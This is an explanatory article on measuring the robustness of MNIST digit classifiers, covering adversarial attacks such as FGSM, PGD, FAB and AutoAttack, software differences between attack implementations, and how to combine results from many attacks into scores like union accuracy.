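# Testing MNIST image classifiers against many adversarial attacks at once

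## Handwritten digits, adversarial attacks and what one test measures

MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s to train and compare image classifiers. An adversarial attack is a procedure that looks for a small change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. An MNIST classifier's accuracy under a single attack depends as much on the strength of the attack as on the classifier. Researchers therefore run a set of attacks, called an attack battery, against the same classifier and combine the results into a measure of its overall robustness.

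### The dataset

The digits in MNIST come from forms that US Census Bureau workers and high-school students filled in by hand. The dataset's makers centred each digit in a grid of 28 by 28 pixels and provided 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. There are ten classes, one per digit. A classifier receives each image as 784 numbers, which researchers usually rescale so that 0 is blank background and 1 is full ink.

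MNIST appeals to robustness researchers mostly for practical reasons. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small neural network for just two passes over the training images, and it labelled 98.63% of the test images correctly. Because the network makes so few errors on unaltered images, nearly all of its errors under attack are caused by the attack. A person can also easily see whether an altered 7 is still a 7. Findings on such simple images may not carry over fully to photographs, but the dataset remains in use. In November 2026 *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) ran two attacks on MNIST classifiers at 41 different strengths, and *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) used MNIST alongside colour photographs and street-view house numbers.

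### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and tested the idea on MNIST and two larger image collections. Given an image x and a wrong label, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard routine. They found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, on every network.

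A classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail on every image after much smaller adversarial changes. For one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes with an average root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused the same network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. In another test by the same group, 51% of digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that they were hardly readable.

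Robustness tests use attacks rather than random trials because an attacker searches for rare failures that random trials would probably miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

The same authors give the definition that most of the field uses. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for an original x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that changes this small don't alter the true digit. If a perturbation turned a 3 into an 8, a classifier that answered "8" would be right.

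### Four ways to measure a change

A budget must specify how distance is measured. Four measures are in common use. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L1 adds up the absolute changes. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. All four are called norms, although L0 is not strictly one.

One possible perturbation of an MNIST image shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1, up or down, like a faint film over the picture. Another adds 0.7 to each pixel in a blank 4-by-4 square and leaves the rest unchanged.

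| Norm | All 784 pixels, by 0.1 each | 16 pixels, by 0.7 each |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 16 |
| L1 | 78.4 | 11.2 |
| L2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The L2 sizes are equal, because 784 × 0.1² and 16 × 0.7² both equal 7.84, whose square root is 2.8. The two changes differ greatly by every other measure. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows the film but not the patch, and an L0 budget of 20 pixels does the opposite. A classifier that resists one of them may well be fooled by the other. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to changes spread over the whole image can be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. Their own experiments use the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

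Published distances are also easy to misread because some software divides by the number of pixels. The attack library *Foolbox* (2017) offers a mean squared distance, which is 0.01 for both perturbations in the table. The 0.058 that Szegedy and colleagues reported is also a per-pixel figure. Multiplying it by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), gives an L2 length of about 1.6.

None of these norms tracks human perception well. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and left the search for a better measure to future work. Carlini and colleagues later called the norm-bounded setting "highly limited", but defended it as a useful exercise because a classifier that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail in more realistic ones.

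A common L-infinity budget for MNIST is 0.3, and people can often still read a digit after noise of that size. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

### What the attacker can see

The norm and the budget are part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker may want a particular label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Attackers' knowledge varies more, from full knowledge of the system, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls "white-box", to little or none, which it calls "black-box". A black-box attacker can still submit images and read the answers.

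Grouping attacks by the information they use is more informative. Gradient-based attacks use the network's internal weights to compute gradients, the derivatives that show how the network's error would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Score-based attacks use only the classifier's confidence in each of the ten digits, and many estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, such as "7" or "1", which doesn't show how close the decision was. An attacker can also avoid querying the target at all by altering images to fool a substitute network and hoping they also fool the target.

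An attack that sees only a classifier's labels does not always do much worse than one that uses its gradients. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) built an attack that starts from a heavily altered image the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original, checking only the label at each step. On 1,000 MNIST digits, its median perturbation works out at an L2 size of about 1.7, against about 1.3 for the best gradient-based attack in their comparison. It also needs far more queries to the classifier.

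Someone evaluating a classifier normally has full access to it, and Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume the attacker does too, on the old security principle that a defence should not depend on its design staying secret. Attacks that ignore some of this information are still useful because some classifiers have gradients that don't help an attack find adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Against these classifiers, an attack that needs only the predicted label may succeed where a gradient-based one gets stuck.

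### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Accuracy under an attack is the share it still gets right after a single attack is run on every image at a stated norm and budget. An image that the classifier gets wrong unmodified counts as wrong in both measures.

Hummel and colleagues tested their small network with two attacks: FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which takes one step along the gradient, and PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes many small steps and stays within the budget throughout. At an L-infinity budget of 0.15, accuracy fell from 98.63% on clean images to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. Both runs used the same network, images and budget, so testing with FGSM alone would have given an accuracy nearly twice as high as the one measured under PGD.

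There is also no reason to treat the 32.47% accuracy as final. Accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54% when the PGD run was repeated from five different random starts, but this shows only that the attack is repeatable, and an attack can miss the same images every time. The PGD run took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.2, while the allowed range is 0.3 wide. A longer run might well have lowered the accuracy further.

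### Adversarial training

That network had no defence. Many of the MNIST classifiers in robustness research have had adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images paired with the correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed a changing pool of adversarial examples into the training data of an MNIST network, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made such examples faster to produce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as two nested problems, in which the network's parameters θ are chosen to minimise the average, over images x with labels y, of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that any allowed perturbation δ can cause. The inner problem is an attack, and the outer one is ordinary training on the attacked images. For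 MNIST they used 40 steps of PGD within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The resulting network scored 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under their strongest attack, a longer PGD run from 20 random starting points. With ordinary training the same design scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. NIST notes that adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat and requires much more computation.

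### Why a failed attack proves nothing

If an attack returns an altered 7 that the classifier classifies as a 1, anyone can check the result by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier on the image. This establishes the weakness regardless of how the attack found the image. If the attack returns nothing, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. Brendel and colleagues complained that it is often extremely hard to tell a robust model from a weak attack.

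For each test image x, let m(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get it wrong, with m(x) = 0 if the classifier is wrong already. The true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with m(x) > ε. No attack can compute m(x) reliably. An attack instead finds a perturbation of some size d(x) that fools the classifier, so d(x) ≥ m(x). If it finds none, treat d(x) as infinite. Every image with m(x) > ε therefore also has d(x) > ε, but some images may have d(x) > ε only because the attack missed a smaller perturbation that works. The measured accuracy, which is the share of images with d(x) > ε, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

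In a public contest, successive attacks lowered the upper bound on one network's robust accuracy. Mądry's group released an adversarially trained network in *MNIST Challenge* (2017) and invited anyone to attack it with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers ran a script that checked the perturbations and counted the correct answers. The network's accuracy was 96.36% under FGSM, 92.52% under a 100-step PGD attack, and 89.62% when PGD was restarted from 50 random points. Outside entrants reduced it to 88.79% by August 2018 and to 88.00% by August 2021. The network's weights stayed the same throughout, so the best attack must have fooled it on at least 836 images that it had classified correctly under FGSM.

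Progress of less than one point in the final three years suggests that the true figure is not far below 88%, but doesn't prove it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given image. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues described such proofs as often intractable even for modestly sized networks.

Accuracy under a single attack can be far higher than worst-case accuracy. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, measured only with FGSM. A budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, so the true accuracy could not have been much above 10%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that accuracy under a known attack is only a proxy for worst-case accuracy, and that a model can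 improve on the proxy without becoming more accurate in the worst case. They turned gradient-free optimisation methods into attacks that cut the accuracy of several recently published defences to near zero.

This is why it helps to run many attacks. If two attacks return perturbations of different sizes for the same image, the smaller one is still at least m(x), so keeping the smaller one for each image gives a valid and possibly tighter upper bound. Adding an attack can never loosen the bound, but how much it helps depends on whether the new attack succeeds on images where the others fail. Carlini and colleagues say that no attack is strongest against every model, and that running many near-identical attacks adds little.

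## Choosing the attacks

Two attacks are near-identical if they search for adversarial examples in the same way, even if their names differ. Most published attacks take one of five approaches: following the gradient for one step, following it for many steps, looking for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, using only the predicted label, or adding random noise.

### One gradient step

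FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at this rule by thinking about linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the total by εmn. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is still ε, but its effect grows with the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with a budget of 0.25 the total increases by 0.25 × 784 = 196 times the average weight magnitude.

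For a linear model that separates 3s from 7s, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. At a budget of 0.25, it raised one such model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network is only roughly linear, and only close to the original image. Its gradient may change direction over a distance of 0.25, but FGSM computes the gradient only once. At the same budget, an undefended neural network had an error rate of 89.4%. FGSM is a useful first check because it needs only one gradient per image, but a longer search will usually find whatever FGSM finds.

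### Many gradient steps

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. Under L-infinity, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.

Other norms need a different step. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses the step of size α, measured in the same norm as the budget, that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. For L-infinity, this gives the sign rule above. For L2, it gives the gradient rescaled to length α. For L1, it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, which is slow, so practical L1 attacks spread each step over several pixels.

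A PGD run can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss any further, even though a better point exists elsewhere within the budget. Evaluators therefore restart it from several random points and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues varied both the steps and the restarts against their adversarially trained MNIST network, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3:

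| Attack | Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The same group started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were all close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. If they were right, most other gradient-based attacks at the same norm and budget are redundant. The conjecture has held up fairly well for L-infinity attacks on that network, since four years of outside entries in the public contest brought its accuracy less than two points below its accuracy under restarted PGD. The conjecture holds up much less well under other norms.

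Momentum variants change PGD only slightly. They replace the current gradient with a running total in which older gradients count for less, so one misleading gradient affects the search direction less. One of them, the momentum iterative method, won a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

### Looking for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget, so each new budget needs a new run. Minimal-perturbation attacks return the smallest perturbation they can find for each image, so a single run gives the accuracy at every budget.

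DeepFool is the simplest of these. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image and estimates how far away each wrong digit is. If f_c is the classifier's score for the correct digit and f_l its score for a wrong digit l, the estimated distance is

d_l = |f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖

The denominator measures how fast the gap between the two scores closes as the image changes. It is an L2 length for L2 distances and an L1 length for L-infinity distances. Suppose a classifier is given an image of a 7, and its score for 7 is 3 points higher than its score for 9 and 4 points higher than its score for 1. If the denominator is 1 for the 9 and 2 for the 1, the distances are 3 and 2. DeepFool moves the image towards the 1, even though 9 has the second-highest score. It then recomputes all the distances from the new point and repeats until the label changes.

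DeepFool is fast, but it stops at the first success and has nothing to keep it close to the original image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, corrected this with FAB, which uses the same distance formula but pulls every step towards the original image. After each success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and keeps searching, so it tends to find smaller and smaller perturbations.

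The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where δ is the perturbation and g is positive while the classifier is correct. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary, so the attack has to run several times to find a good value. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) avoids this search. It follows the gradient's direction while keeping the perturbed image at a set distance from the original. After each step, it slightly reduces that distance if the classifier is wrong or increases it if the classifier is right. DDN works in L2, and FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends a similar idea to all four norms.

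Minimal-perturbation attacks sometimes succeed where PGD fails. Croce and Hein compared attacks on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 classifiers at five budgets each, giving 30 cases per norm. Under L2, PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy 9.5 points higher than the best attack did on average, and 64.8 points higher in the worst case. FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack, was never more than 1.6 points behind the best with the same number of restarts. Under L-infinity, FAB was slightly better than PGD on average, but its worst result was 17.1 points behind the best attack, compared with 10.7 for PGD. Each attack works in some cases where the other does poorly, so it makes sense to run both.

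FAB was also faster. For 1,000 MNIST images, PGD took 3,825 seconds to cover five L2 or L-infinity budgets, and FAB took 1,613 seconds. Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD could be faster if it skipped images on which it had already fooled the classifier at a smaller budget.

### Using only the label

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, introduced the pointwise attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible:

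1. Turn random pixels black or white until the classifier gives a wrong answer.
2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time. Restore each to its original value if the answer stays wrong, and otherwise leave it changed.
3. Repeat the second step until no pixel can go back.

The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues looks for a misclassified image at a small L2 distance from the original. At each step it tries a random sideways move followed by a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the classifier still misclassifies it.

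The choice of attacks matters a great deal on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues tested their network with PGD under L2, it seemed to keep quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, which is large enough that it could confuse people. Schott and colleagues attacked the same defence with a wider set of attacks and fooled it with L2 and L0 perturbations as small as those that fool an undefended network. Maini and colleagues trained a network of the same design in the same way. It scored 90.3% under their L-infinity attacks at a budget of 0.3, but only 13.6% under their L2 attacks at a budget of 2.0.

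Maini and colleagues also trained many MNIST networks to resist attacks under three norms at once. Nearly all of them kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks alone, and it was largely the pointwise attack that brought accuracy below that. The vulnerable networks tended to have first-layer filters that act as thresholds and ignore small changes in a pixel. Below the threshold, the gradient through such a filter is zero, so it doesn't show that a large change to the same pixel would work (a form of gradient masking). The pointwise attack avoids this problem because it makes large changes from the start and doesn't use gradients.

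### Random noise

The Gaussian noise attack changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The salt-and-pepper attack turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. In *Foolbox*, both search for the smallest amount of noise that changes the classifier's label.

Noise is weak because its effects mostly cancel out. Suppose all the linear classifier's weights have magnitude m. If each pixel moves by ε in a random direction, the total typically changes by about εm√n, which is 28εm for an MNIST image. FGSM changes it by 784εm within the same budget, or 28 times as much.

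Schott and colleagues ran the two noise attacks as baselines. If noise alone makes a classifier fail, no more sophisticated attack is needed to show that it isn't robust. Salt-and-pepper noise also changes a few pixels completely, which no attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can do. But the pointwise attack starts from the same noise and then removes the parts not needed to cause the misclassification, so running both adds little.

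### How a battery reaches dozens of entries

Maini and colleagues used the following battery on MNIST. "Own" marks their own version of PGD, and the rest came from *Foolbox*.

| Norm and budget | Gradient-based | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | PGD (own), PGD, FGSM, momentum | none |
| L2, 2.0 | PGD (own), PGD, DeepFool, DDN, Carlini-Wagner | boundary, pointwise, Gaussian noise |
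| L1, 10 | PGD (own) | pointwise, salt and pepper |

The table has 15 entries but only ten algorithms, because PGD appears five times and the pointwise attack twice. The pointwise and salt-and-pepper attacks are L0 attacks, but they also fit an L1 budget. A pixel can change by at most 1, so altering ten pixels changes the image by at most 10 in L1 distance. Thirteen entries ran with ten random restarts each. The other two, DDN and the boundary attack, ran once. DDN always starts from the same point, so restarts would not have helped it, and the boundary attack already makes 25 trials at every step. That comes to 132 runs for each of the 1,000 test images.

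A battery of attacks can grow much larger without any new algorithms. Running PGD with three norms, two loss functions, ten target settings (any wrong digit, or each of the nine wrong digits in turn) and ten restarts takes 3 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 600 runs per image. Repeating them in a second software library doubles the total to 1,200.

These multipliers vary a lot in how much they add. A new norm adds the most, because it allows perturbations that the other norms forbid. Restarts add something if the attack has a random element. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD by 2.8 points, while aiming at specific digits lowered it by only half a point.

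The choice of loss function often makes little difference, but occasionally the effect is large. When Mądry and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with one from Carlini and Wagner, PGD became slightly weaker (94.0% accuracy instead of 93.2%). Croce and Hein found a much larger effect on a defended CIFAR-10 network whose scores were very large. When the correct class is far ahead, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. PGD left the network with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing all the scores by a million changes none of the predictions, but it cut accuracy under the same attack to 12.9%, and a larger step size cut it to 2.5%. FAB, which doesn't use cross-entropy, cut accuracy to 0.3% with no adjustment.

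A tester can check whether an entry adds diversity by counting the images on which only that entry fools the classifier. If the count is zero on several different classifiers, the entry is probably redundant. Redundant entries waste computing time and distort any average taken across attacks, since a method with five entries is counted five times.

### The same attack in different software

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found in *AttackBench* that two implementations of the same attack often give different results. This benchmark of gradient-based attacks came out as a preprint in 2024 and at the AAAI conference in 2025. It covers 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the inventors' own code. Counting every combination of attack, norm and software separately gives 102 implementations, 42 of them for L2.

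All the experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and none used MNIST. The researchers ran all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and 35 of them on four ImageNet classifiers. (They report 815 runs in total, although these numbers give only 510 and 140, or 650.)

Earlier comparisons often gave some attacks far more computing time than others. Here every attack got the same 2,000 passes through the network per image. A forward pass computes the scores and a backward pass computes the gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the classifier counts the passes. Once an attack has used them up, the wrapper returns a correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish but gets no more information about the classifier. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found during the run, because some implementations return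 the last one even if an earlier one was better.

Giving every attack the same limit of 2,000 passes is fairer than setting no limit, but it doesn't suit every attack equally well. PGD and other fixed-budget attacks had to split their passes among ten trial values of ε to find the smallest one that worked. Most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack take 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run several times, so the researchers had to shorten it drastically. This may partly explain its low ranking in some of the results.

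Each implementation was scored on how close its perturbations came to the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark, with 100% for a perfect match. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size (APGD) scored 97.5%, ordinary PGD 93.2%, FGSM 62.9% and DeepFool 46.8%. Under L2, DDN and APGD tied for first at 92.9%. No attack reached 100%, so even the best missed some smaller perturbations that others found. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient, most reduce their step size as they go, and only a few use momentum.

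The gaps between versions of the same attack were sometimes larger than the gaps between different attacks. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. With no cap on passes, the gap might well be smaller. In another case, the original code was the weaker version. On ImageNet, APGD from the AdvLib library scored 95.9% under L2 and 97% under L-infinity, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The researchers noticed that the two versions use different loss functions by default.

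They also found outright bugs. The paper announces five programming errors and describes three:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, a gradient-based successor to the boundary attack, crashes unless the classifier gets every starting image wrong.
- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks fails on a batch of images if one of them has a label equal to the number of classes.
- The L0 version of FMN in *Foolbox* crashes while projecting the image back into the allowed range.

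A weak attack implementation that runs to the end is more dangerous than one that crashes, because a crash is obvious, while the high accuracy left by a weak attack looks like robustness. A simple check is to remove the limit on perturbation size. A working attack should then succeed on every image, since it can change every pixel freely. In this test, the *Foolbox* version of the Brendel-Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under L1. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise auditing an implementation before relying on it.

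*Foolbox* raises the second part of its version number whenever an update could change benchmark results. It recommends that users report the version along with the images, attacks, distance measure and any settings they changed.

### A small fixed set

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, takes the opposite approach to a battery of dozens. It always runs the same four attacks in the same order, and the user has no settings to tune:

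1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, aimed at any wrong class. The attack halves its step size when the loss stops rising.
2. APGD aimed at one wrong class at a time, with a loss that compares the scores of the correct class and the target. This loss divides by the differences between the top scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it.
3. FAB, also aimed at one wrong class at a time.
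4. Square, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps. It uses the classifier's scores but no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to fool. The set has some variety, with two loss functions, a minimal-perturbation attack and a gradient-free attack. Because laboratories all run the same procedure, their results are easier to compare.

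Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, presented in July 2025, tested how much each part contributes. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four defended classifiers, one of which relies on hiding its gradients. These are the results at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for that classifier and for one of the three others, without random starting points:

| Attacks run so far | Ordinary defence: images fooled | Passes per image | Hidden gradients: images fooled | Passes per image |
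|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, any wrong class | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD, one class at a time | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On one of the three ordinary defences, FAB and Square accounted for 78% of the computation but didn't fool the classifier on any additional images. The results were almost the same for the other two. On the classifier with hidden gradients, Square succeeded on another 10.9% of the images after three gradient-based attacks had failed on them.

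Melis and colleagues also switched two optional features on and off. One averages the gradient over random alterations of the image, which helps against defences that randomise their inputs, though none of the four classifiers had such a defence. The other is a random starting point. Each typically changed the result by 0.1 points or less. This doesn't contradict the gains that Mądry and colleagues got from restarts, because Melis and colleagues compared a random start with a fixed one, not many starts with one.

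Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary defences and the full set when an evaluator suspects hidden gradients. But evaluators often discover hidden gradients only because a gradient-free attack, such as Square, succeeds where the others failed. Leaving out Square by default saves time but makes hidden gradients easier to miss. That seems unwise on MNIST, since networks trained against L-infinity attacks often have hidden gradients under other norms.

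### What a battery for MNIST needs

How attacks rank on photographs is only a rough guide to how they rank on MNIST. Croce and Hein report that aiming FAB at one class at a time almost always works better than the ordinary version on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but almost always works worse on MNIST. An evaluator should therefore try candidate attacks on a few MNIST classifiers before choosing a set.

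The attacks should cover at least the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The L-infinity-trained network that did badly under L2 attacks scored only 4.2% under L1 attacks with a budget of 10. Testing it in only one norm would have missed most of its weaknesses.

Each norm needs at least one strong gradient-based attack and one that works without gradients. Maini and colleagues used no gradient-free attack under L-infinity, and Square could fill that gap. A reasonable minimum would be PGD and FAB under all three norms, plus Square for L-infinity, the boundary attack for L2 and the pointwise attack for L1, for a total of nine entries from five algorithms. Adding DDN or a second loss function for PGD would be more useful than adding FGSM or another library's version of PGD, though the latter could help check the software.

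Every attack with a random element should be run several times. Maini and colleagues used ten restarts and urged others to do the same, because restarts significantly raised success rates in their tests, especially for attacks that don't use gradients.

Finally, each attack should use the same number of steps, restarts and passes on every classifier in a comparison. The shortest and longest PGD tests by Mądry and colleagues gave accuracies almost four percentage points apart for the same network. If one classifier got the short test and another the long one, a difference of that size could come entirely from the testing. Gradient-based attacks can share one limit, such as the 2,000 passes in *AttackBench*. Label-only attacks need a higher limit because each query gives them so little information, and the evaluator should report it separately.

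## Combining many results into one score

Testing a classifier against many attacks produces a table with one row per test image and one column per attack. The entry c(i, j) is 1 if the classifier still classifies image i correctly after attack j, and 0 if it doesn't. With 1,000 images and 15 attacks, the table has 15,000 entries. Researchers usually reduce the table to one score per classifier, and that score depends heavily on how they combine the entries.

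An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has a 0 in every column, since an attacker can submit it unchanged. Carlini and colleagues note that papers vary on this, and many count only images that the classifier gets right without an attack. The choice makes little difference on MNIST, where clean accuracy is usually close to 99%, but it can matter on harder datasets.

### Three summaries of one table

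Suppose there are n images and k attacks. The accuracy under attack j is the average of column j:

A(j) = (1/n) · Σᵢ c(i, j)

The mean accuracy across attacks is the average of these column averages:

M = (1/k) · Σⱼ A(j)

The accuracy under the single strongest attack is the lowest column average:

S = minⱼ A(j)

Union accuracy is the share of images that no attack in the battery makes the classifier get wrong:

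U = (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j)

S averages over the images and then takes the minimum over attacks, while U takes each image's minimum over attacks first and then averages. An image therefore counts as correct in U only if every entry in its row is 1.

The three figures always satisfy U ≤ S ≤ M. The lowest of several numbers can't exceed their average, so S ≤ M. For any attack j, the lowest entry in each row is no higher than the entry in column j, so the average of the lowest entries is no higher than A(j). Since this includes the strongest attack, U ≤ S. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, applies the same rule to norms, where union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any one norm.

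There is also a limit on how far U can fall. Let E(j) = 1 − A(j) be the error under attack j. Then

1 − U ≤ E(1) + E(2) + … + E(k)

The sum on the right counts each image once for every attack that succeeds on it, so it counts every image in the union error at least once.

These bounds are useful when a paper gives only the accuracy under each attack. If the accuracies are 90%, 95% and 97%, the errors are 10%, 5% and 3%, and union accuracy must lie between 82% and 90%. Knowing the clean accuracy narrows the range. If the classifier gets 1% of the images wrong before any attack, adding the three errors counts those images three times. Counting them once gives a union error of at most 1 + 9 + 4 + 2 = 16%, so union accuracy is at least 84%.

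As more attacks are added, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. If fifteen attacks each have an error of 10%, the union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. The exact value can only be computed from the full table, so an evaluator should compute U before discarding the rows, and ideally publish the rows too.

### An example with ten images

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on ten images, and each attack fools the classifier on three of them. The accuracy under each attack is 70%, so M and S are both 70%. U depends on which images the attacks succeed on. If all three succeed on the same three images, U is also 70%. If they succeed on different images, it is only 10%:

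| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 4, 5, 6 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 7, 8, 9 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 10% |

The mean is the same in both cases because it depends only on the total number of zeros in the table, which is nine out of 30 in each.

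Partial overlap gives a score in between. If attack A succeeds on images 1 to 3, B on 3 to 5 and C on 5 to 7, union accuracy is 30%. If the attacks' successes were statistically independent, an image would survive all three with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. Real attacks probably overlap more than that, because almost any attack will succeed on a badly written digit. Multiplying the separate accuracies is therefore not a safe substitute for checking the rows.

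The summaries also respond differently to a change in the battery. Adding a fourth attack that never succeeds raises the mean from 70% to 77.5% but leaves S and U unchanged. Adding ten such attacks would raise the mean to 93%. An evaluator can raise any classifier's mean by including weak attacks, or lower it by including several versions of the strongest one. Neither affects union accuracy, which changes only when an attack succeeds on an image that had survived all the others.

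Each new attack can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged, so a classifier tested against 15 attacks will tend to score worse than an equally robust one tested against five. Comparing two classifiers' union accuracies is fair only if both were tested against the same attacks.

### Attack bundling

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, described a tool for computing the per-image worst case and added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks. The technique, called attack bundling, treats the whole battery as one attack that runs every attack on each image and keeps whichever adversarial example works best.

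Goodfellow was responding to two habits in published papers. One was to report only the error under each attack. In a made-up example, a classifier has an error of 1% on clean images and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. An attacker who uses the third attack succeeds almost every time, even though the classifier's mean accuracy under the three attacks is 62%. A reader might still think the classifier does well because it withstands the other two attacks.

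The other habit was to report only the highest error in the list, which is S. This gives the right answer in the example above, but it can greatly understate the union error. If each of 100 attacks succeeds on a different one of 100 images, accuracy under the strongest attack is 99% and union accuracy is zero. With more images and attacks in the same pattern, the gap between S and U approaches 100 points.

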